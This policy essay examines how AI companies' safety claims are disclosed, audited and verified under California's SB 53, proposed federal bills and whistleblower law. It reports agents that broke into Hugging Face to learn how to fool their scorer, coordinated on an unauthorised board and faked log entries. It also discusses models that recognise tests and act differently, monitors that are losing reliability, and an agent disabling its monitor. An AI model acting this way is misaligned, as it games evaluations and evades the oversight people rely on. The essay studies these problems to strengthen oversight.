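Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure*. They argue that a policy works when people can easily use the information in a decision they are already making, and when the company notices their changed decisions and responds. Restaurant hygiene grades fit this well, because diners see the grade at the door and owners notice empty tables. This requires figures that people can compare, a real choice, and consequences for the company when its figures are bad. Someone outside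 the company must also be able to measure the result, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed.

Who sees the information can matter a great deal. American mining companies' safety records were already public on a government website when a 2010 law required companies listed on the stock market to repeat them in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to. Injuries fell by 13 percent and safety citations by 11 percent, although the law had revealed nothing new. Listed mining companies differ from unlisted ones in other ways, but the study has a comparison group, which the pollution inventory lacks.

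In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure mostly fails. They say that people facing an unfamiliar and complicated choice don't want to learn about it, that they skip or misunderstand the document, and that each new disclosure competes with hundreds of others for their attention. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators like disclosure because it costs the state little and lets them say they have acted, so it can take the place of a rule that would work better.

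This argument is strong against expecting ChatGPT users to read safety frameworks, but weaker against requiring reports to a regulator, whose staff are paid to read them, can compare companies and can ask questions. It doesn't matter that customers miss a problem if one competent official notices it. But Volkswagen deceived professional readers too, and an agency with few staff can be overloaded with information, just as consumers can.

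### How AI disclosure measures up

SB 53 does little to make companies' disclosures comparable. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), the law prescribes no particular standards for them, and developers simply explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20 percent of its attempts. One company might report 20 percent. Another with an identical model might allow ten independent attempts per task, count the task as completed if any attempt succeeds, and report 89 percent. Both figures would be true, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the second model was more dangerous.

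The contents of reports on internal use are even less settled. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what such reports should contain. They propose that companies cover each internal model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and who oversees it. If California adopted a common form along these lines, its officials could at least compare companies' answers.

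AI disclosure also lacks an obvious audience that can act on it. A diner can avoid a dirty restaurant, but nobody can opt out of the risk from somebody else's AI agent. Large business customers could switch suppliers and legislators could change the law, but the state office that receives the reports can't stop a company from training or using a model.

Disclosure has had some negative consequences for OpenAI, but mostly outside SB 53. OpenAI's admissions about its agents have led to a parliamentary inquiry in Australia and a lawsuit in California. SB 53 itself allows no private lawsuits for noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The pollution inventory partly avoided singling out the most candid company by making every large factory in an industry report on the same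 day, so the public could see which was worst.

Independent researchers can measure some released models, but they can rarely measure what happens inside companies. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that independent researchers discovered some of the agents' breakouts before the companies disclosed them. Those researchers could find only what had reached the outside world.

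### Did safety frameworks get stronger?

SB 53 probably hasn't transformed the leading companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international AI rules, found that the strictest American bills had failed, while those that became law were more modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Such a law could still push companies that lag behind to catch up, or stop the leaders from weakening their current practices.

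The best evidence so far is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). Zhu collected every public version that could be found of 12 companies' safety frameworks, and compared older and newer versions for the seven companies that had revised theirs. For each promise in the older text, Zhu checked whether the newer one keeps, strengthens, weakens or drops it, and whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed this. The table groups the 12 revisions studied by whether they came before or after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its totals for new promises are sums of the study's counts for each revision.

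| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises weakened, dropped or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
| Promises strengthened | 31 | 45 |
| New promises | 52 | 121 |
| Share of changes to existing promises that weakened them | 78% | 72% |
| Share of all changes that the company's account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

The last row leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

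The companies kept weakening existing promises at nearly the same rate, but they added more than twice as many new ones. Meta accounts for 57 of the 121 new promises, so the increase is less widespread than it looks. Counting promises also treats them as equally important, even though a new promise to hold an annual meeting doesn't make up for dropping a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

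SB 53 may have had little to do with this. The two groups contain different companies, and the "before" group includes a version that xAI dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect and three months after the governor signed it. EU rules were arriving at about the same time. AI models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no other person coded the promises independently. Zhu concludes that there are too few revisions to say what effect the law had.

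SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes, but a justification can leave out a lot. Across all revisions that came with an explanation, companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a promise and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the figures fall to 33 and 30 percent, so companies mentioned weakenings almost as often as strengthenings, but less clearly. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it weakens or strengthens a promise.

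xAI's June 2026 revision of its framework made 44 changes that Zhu considers material, 24 of which weakened existing promises. Zhu found no published account of these changes. That doesn't establish a violation of SB 53, because the law doesn't define a material modification and Zhu's test applies to individual promises, not to the framework as a whole.

### Specific promises and easier ones

No study has scored the same frameworks for specificity before and after SB 53, but Zhu's examples suggest that some became vaguer. Until June 2026, xAI promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version replaces that number with a statement that xAI applies risk criteria with a margin of security. Google DeepMind removed a figure in 2025, before the law took effect. One of its warning levels used to give twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI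 progress as an example, and now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". However, Google DeepMind's 2026 revision strengthened ten promises and weakened six, so the companies did not all move in the same direction.

Microsoft provides the clearest sign that a company relaxed a promise to match the law. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its list of changes that it had adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a review once a year, so Microsoft apparently adopted the legal minimum as its new standard, although on a fairly minor point.

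Other companies gave different reasons for larger changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and said it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable "in the current environment". Meta's framework used to rule out releasing any model Meta rated as high-risk. It now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and Meta openly includes this in its list of changes. Both companies may also have wanted to avoid penalties for breaking a strict promise, but the documents don't show this.

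### Has anyone paid for breaking a promise?

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that the company didn't appear to have added them.

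OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed that the model couldn't work independently for long periods, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

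To enforce the promise, the state would have had to show what OpenAI's sentence meant, and then show that the model could work independently for long enough. OpenAI itself had no agreed way to measure this. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Because the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in rests on older laws, a win would be little evidence of whether SB 53's own penalties deter anyone, though it could make companies more careful about what they promise and do. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced a subpoena in September, also mentioned that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, but the state has not published any results.

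From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents that companies report, which will be the first official figures. The first summary may list very few incidents, since the state decided that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. A low number could mean that the models caused few incidents, that companies failed to notice some, or that the law didn't require companies to report them.

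## Who can check that what companies say is true?

An official can't tell what a short list of incidents means unless someone outside the companies examines the evidence behind it. Verification is this outside check of whether a company's claims are true. How much the checker can establish depends largely on what they get to see.

### What each level of access can reveal

Suppose a developer says that its new model can't break into a bank's computers and has never tried to. An outsider can test whether the model has the skill by giving it tasks and reading the results. Researchers call this black-box access, and anyone with an account has a weak form of it. If the model gets into a copy of a bank's network, the developer was wrong. If the model fails, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the skill, a safeguard blocked it, or the tester gave it poor tools. A tester learns more from a version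 without safeguards, and still more by also reading the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes for itself while working. Companies usually don't show customers these notes in full.

A tester with white-box access can also inspect the model's parameters and the calculations it performs, and can train it a little further. If the model then quickly becomes good at hacking, it probably had much of the skill already. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. But the parameters alone aren't enough to explain a model's behaviour, and companies guard them closely because anyone who copies them has the model.

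Neither method can show whether the model has ever tried to break into a bank. To find that out, a checker needs the company's records, such as logs of earlier runs, training data and internal test results, and a chance to ask staff what the records mean. Records can also show whether testers received the same model that employees use, and who knew about a problem. But the company decides what to log and what to hand over, so the checker also needs a way to find out whether the records are complete.

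METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wants people investigating a misbehaving model to be able to search its training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave outside researchers some of this access. It invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI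 asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could still describe the scope and terms of its work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it in the report.

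The investigators planned to stay for two days. OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion to select about 285 transcripts for them, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. When the investigators used their drafts to point out gaps, OpenAI asked them back twice and supplied more material. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board the agents had built, and had questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

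They found much that OpenAI's first announcements had left out. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test. A company that thought its agents were trying to steal the answers might just secure the answers, which would do little to stop agents from attacking someone else's servers to get a better score.

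The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so a company could in principle have doctored both, but it would have had to make them match.

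### What the investigators could not find out

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could read what the model had written but couldn't run it again, so they couldn't test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, and whether they had used the same board to attack anyone else.

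The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* objects that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to a single week. The agreed period was two and a half weeks, but nearly all the data came from the last week. The objection is fair in substance, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and readers need to know what happened in those earlier weeks to judge whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the longer period and says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

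The investigators also had more material than anyone could read in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis but made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data when drafting a chart. It also tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view, and Wijk called it "very credulous". METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have caught any. A rival company's model might have been less of a worry, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product read its transcripts.

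METR admits in a footnote that it worried that embarrassing OpenAI in its report could deter other companies from inviting researchers in after their next serious incident. METR writes that this worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Most auditors presumably feel the same pressure, but few are this frank about it. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to the news site CalMatters.

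METR and Redwood got deeper access in a second exercise at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August and examined the company's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. This time they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

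In these two cases, the researchers who saw more could publish less. A company risks more when it shows outsiders its code, and AI companies reportedly fear that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals. Auditors could get around this by sending their full findings to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, but neither exercise included one.

### Who pays, who chooses and who writes the test

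Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution board. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

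The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. It would also be harder to copy in AI, where there are few qualified evaluators to choose from at random and checking their work takes more than a second reading from the same chimney. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the company they audit doesn't control their income.

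The US government has so far left companies in control of these checks. On 29 September 2026, six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports to a committee of its board. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that it also carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

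The government may still change this arrangement. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the federal task force on AI, has suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials can still verify compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Under the current accord, a company that dislikes one auditor's conclusions can hire another, and outsiders may never learn why.

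Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI endorsed it. But making an audit compulsory doesn't by itself make the auditor independent, as Gujarat's factories showed.

California is trying to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that can assess models (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). An early version of AB 1405 would also have let people report misconduct by registered auditors, according to a California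 Senate analysis. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the verification organisations, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), although Newsom has since ordered it to move faster. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described these organisations as super-auditors, able to judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum. Technology trade associations opposed the bill.

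Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had proposed something similar in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies that write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part. As an incentive, those that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The private bodies could also update standards faster than a legislature could. The danger is that developers will pick the most lenient body. The government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, but officials would have to notice the leniency first, and they would know less about the models than the body did.

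In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA and pay its fees. It inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

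| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who writes the test or standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions |
| White House accord | The company | The company | No set method; the companies are to develop standards together |
| Ball's proposal | Presumably the developer | The developer, among licensed bodies | The private body |
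| FINRA | All member firms | The law, since firms must join | FINRA, mostly with the SEC's approval |

A FINRA for AI would at least stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, and a common fund would pay the inspectors, as in Gujarat. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body might depend on half a dozen companies for nearly all its income, and those companies would also employ most of the people qualified to work for it.

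FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its board found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources about certificates sold by the financier Allen Stanford, years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997 and didn't stop him either, so the case isn't a clear argument for public regulators.

### Public testers that need permission

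Government institutes avoid some of these conflicts. Taxpayers fund them, they write their own tests, and they don't need a company to hire them again. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public versions and give the models tasks such as finding flaws in software, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The institute said in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to £1.5 billion of public computing.

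That is roughly nine times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for the computing for 25 investigations like METR's, which examined part of one incident, and leave nothing for salaries. CAISI could accept free computing from the companies, as METR did, but then a company could make an investigation harder by providing less.

The institutes also depend on companies for access to the models. A June 2026 order by President Trump set up government testing of frontier models before release but made it voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The leading companies may cooperate because withholding their next model from the testers would bring some bad publicity, though it would bring much less if nobody outside the company knew the model existed.

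Public testers can have accidents too. After agents acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's tests, the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It resumed most of its work around the start of October 2026, with tighter limits on internet access and staff watching the tests as they ran (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). More outside testing would increase the risk of accidents, because each new organisation that runs dangerous models without safeguards is another place from which they can escape. It may be safer for outside testers to work at the company than for the company to send them the model.

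### Three bills in Congress

A tester with legal power doesn't need a company's permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

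| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government does | Can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Must approve an advanced model before release | Sets binding safety standards and can block a release |

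The SAFE AI Act comes closest to closing the information gap, because its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally or released them. They would work on site, where the records and staff are, and the company couldn't end their contract. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

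Evaluators working inside a company would be easier for that company to capture, and they would answer to the president's administration. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research, so the public may learn nothing from a government test. MONITOR and FRONTIER, which use outside verifiers, would give more people this knowledge, but they would have to settle who chooses and pays the verifiers, as Gujarat's factories showed.

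The SAFE AI Act would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-5. In the meantime, the Secretary could halt models but wouldn't have the evaluators needed to determine which ones to halt.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of them. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hasn't signed on to the revised version.

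Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override some state laws. Officials would have much better information than they have now, but much less freedom to act on it than under the congressional bills. AI companies have an interest in that combination, though requiring a judge's agreement also protects against officials who might block a model for political reasons.

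### California's November proposals

California may act before Congress does. In September 2026 Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should strengthen its AI laws. In his order, he suggested placing a verification organisation on site at each frontier company and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The resulting paper, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

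The paper recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests. They would get enough access to do the work and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. OpenAI could remove whatever it wanted from METR's published report. Under this plan, a company might still keep some details from the public, but not from the regulator.

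The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the paper also asks the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that companies no longer pick their own. This may be one of the paper's most valuable suggestions if the Gujarat result carries over, but it is only something to consider. Companies would still pay the fees, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would make each audit more expensive, giving companies a reason to buy as little auditing as the law allowed, so the state would need to specify how much was enough.

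Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident. For Hugging Face, the wider definition would have mattered more than the deadline. With a 48-hour limit, officials would have learned of the incident before the public only if the 48 hours had started from an earlier alarm, such as the one on 27 June.

Early warning would matter a great deal if the state also gained the power to shut models down. Under the proposal, officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order once the danger passed and investigate afterwards. These conditions fit Pettit's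 idea that people should be able to contest power over them. But in July officials could not have used such a power to protect Hugging Face, because the attack was over before they knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

The paper's proposals would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. None of these proposals is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with it quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the debate on independent evaluation.

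### What no test can prove

Even an auditor with full access and complete independence couldn't prove through testing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A single success shows that a model can do something, but after any number of failures, someone else may still succeed with better tools, more time or a cleverer set of instructions. When a company says that testing found no dangerous ability, readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried.

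Rare misbehaviour is difficult to rule out by testing. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n test runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. When all n runs have gone well, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the model could still misbehave once in every 1,000 runs. At a million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 1,000 incidents daily.

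Anthropic's first review of its own records found one break-in for every 47,000 test runs. At that rate, an auditor who watched 10,000 runs would have had about a four in five chance of seeing no break-ins. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one would have required about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic reviewed. Few outsiders could afford that, which is a good reason to give them the company's logs instead of making them run their own tests.

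These calculations also assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already tell the two apart with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. A model that recognises a test may do worse than it could on dangerous skills, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that the problem will become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it. More test runs don't help, because runs that a model recognises as tests reveal little about what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

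Companies therefore also watch their agents while they work, often by having one AI model review another's actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that such monitoring is becoming less dependable too. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

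Tests still find many dangerous abilities, and a bad result is informative even when a good one isn't. But outside checkers should also ask for logs of a model's ordinary work. These show what the model did when it had less reason to suspect a test, so they can be better evidence than another round of questions. The logs need checking too, because about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained entries that the agents had faked. Those entries all appeared to be small trials, and an investigator can be sure of catching larger forgeries only by comparing the logs with a record the agents couldn't access.

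## Can employees tell the authorities what companies do not?

A company can choose which logs an investigator sees, but it can't easily hide a problem from the staff who run its systems. These employees know which tests the company skipped and which alarms their colleagues dismissed. If the company never releases a model, an employee may be the only source of information about it that the company doesn't control.

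Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats cited this account, which they took from The New York Times, in an October 2026 letter to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers without mentioning the warnings.

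### How a warning reaches an agency

Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent her company uses internally has been switching off the tool that monitors it. She tells her manager, who thinks it is a bug and wants to keep to the schedule. She considers telling the government.

An employee's contract probably forbids her to share confidential information, which includes almost everything about an internal model. The law may override the contract when she reports to an authority, but she may not know exactly when, and asking the company's lawyers would reveal that she is considering it. If she loses her job, she could also lose a lot of money, because much of her pay is probably in shares and departing employees usually forfeit any that haven't vested.

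The agent's behaviour may also be dangerous but legal, and most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body, and they think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. A federal law does protect people who warn of "substantial and specific" dangers, but it covers only government employees.

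Even if the engineer is willing to take the risk, she needs to reach someone who understands her report and can act on it. When OpenAI itself told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, the agency's staff treated it as a minor bug. CAISI's testers would probably understand a report about an agent that disables its monitor, but they can't order the company to do anything. A state attorney general can sue, but may have few staff who can tell a serious failure from a harmless one.

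### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported at the time that he was one of eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. OpenAI backed down after journalists published the terms.

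The promise covered criticism as well as secrets, so a former employee could break it by giving an opinion about published facts. Outsiders also had trouble discovering it, because most of the people who knew the terms best had agreed to keep quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They added that whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

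### What the law protects now

California's SB 53 deals with several of these problems, but its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who discovers the disabled monitor while repairing a server probably doesn't. She would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. California's November proposals would extend the AI protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports.

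A developer may not punish these safety employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law uses the same threshold for a catastrophe here as elsewhere, and Sayidali and colleagues criticise it as too high. But employees can also report any violation of SB 53's disclosure and safety rules, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, though they have less to report if the framework is vague. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that a person will review every alarm, a safety researcher can report that nobody does, and doesn't have to predict a catastrophe.

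They may take these concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. However, the general whistleblower law may protect someone who tells the Office about a violation.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. Anonymity may not protect an employee much if only four people knew about the problem, because the company could guess who reported it.

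If a safety employee sues over a dismissal, they must show that their report more likely than not contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden on the company matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. A judge can also intervene before trial and, when deciding whether to do so, must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

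New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper, who studied it in January 2026. But the state's general labour law, which is not specific to AI, protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. It also covers former employees and many contractors. An engineer in New York may therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco.

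| | California: SB 53 | EU: Whistleblower Directive | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Danger to the public, violations of federal law on AI, and security weaknesses |
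| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Not law |

The EU AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025 and has technical staff who can read them. If a European employer punishes a worker who has made a report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. But most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. A researcher there can write to the AI Office, but European employment law may not protect their job, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the permitted recipients.

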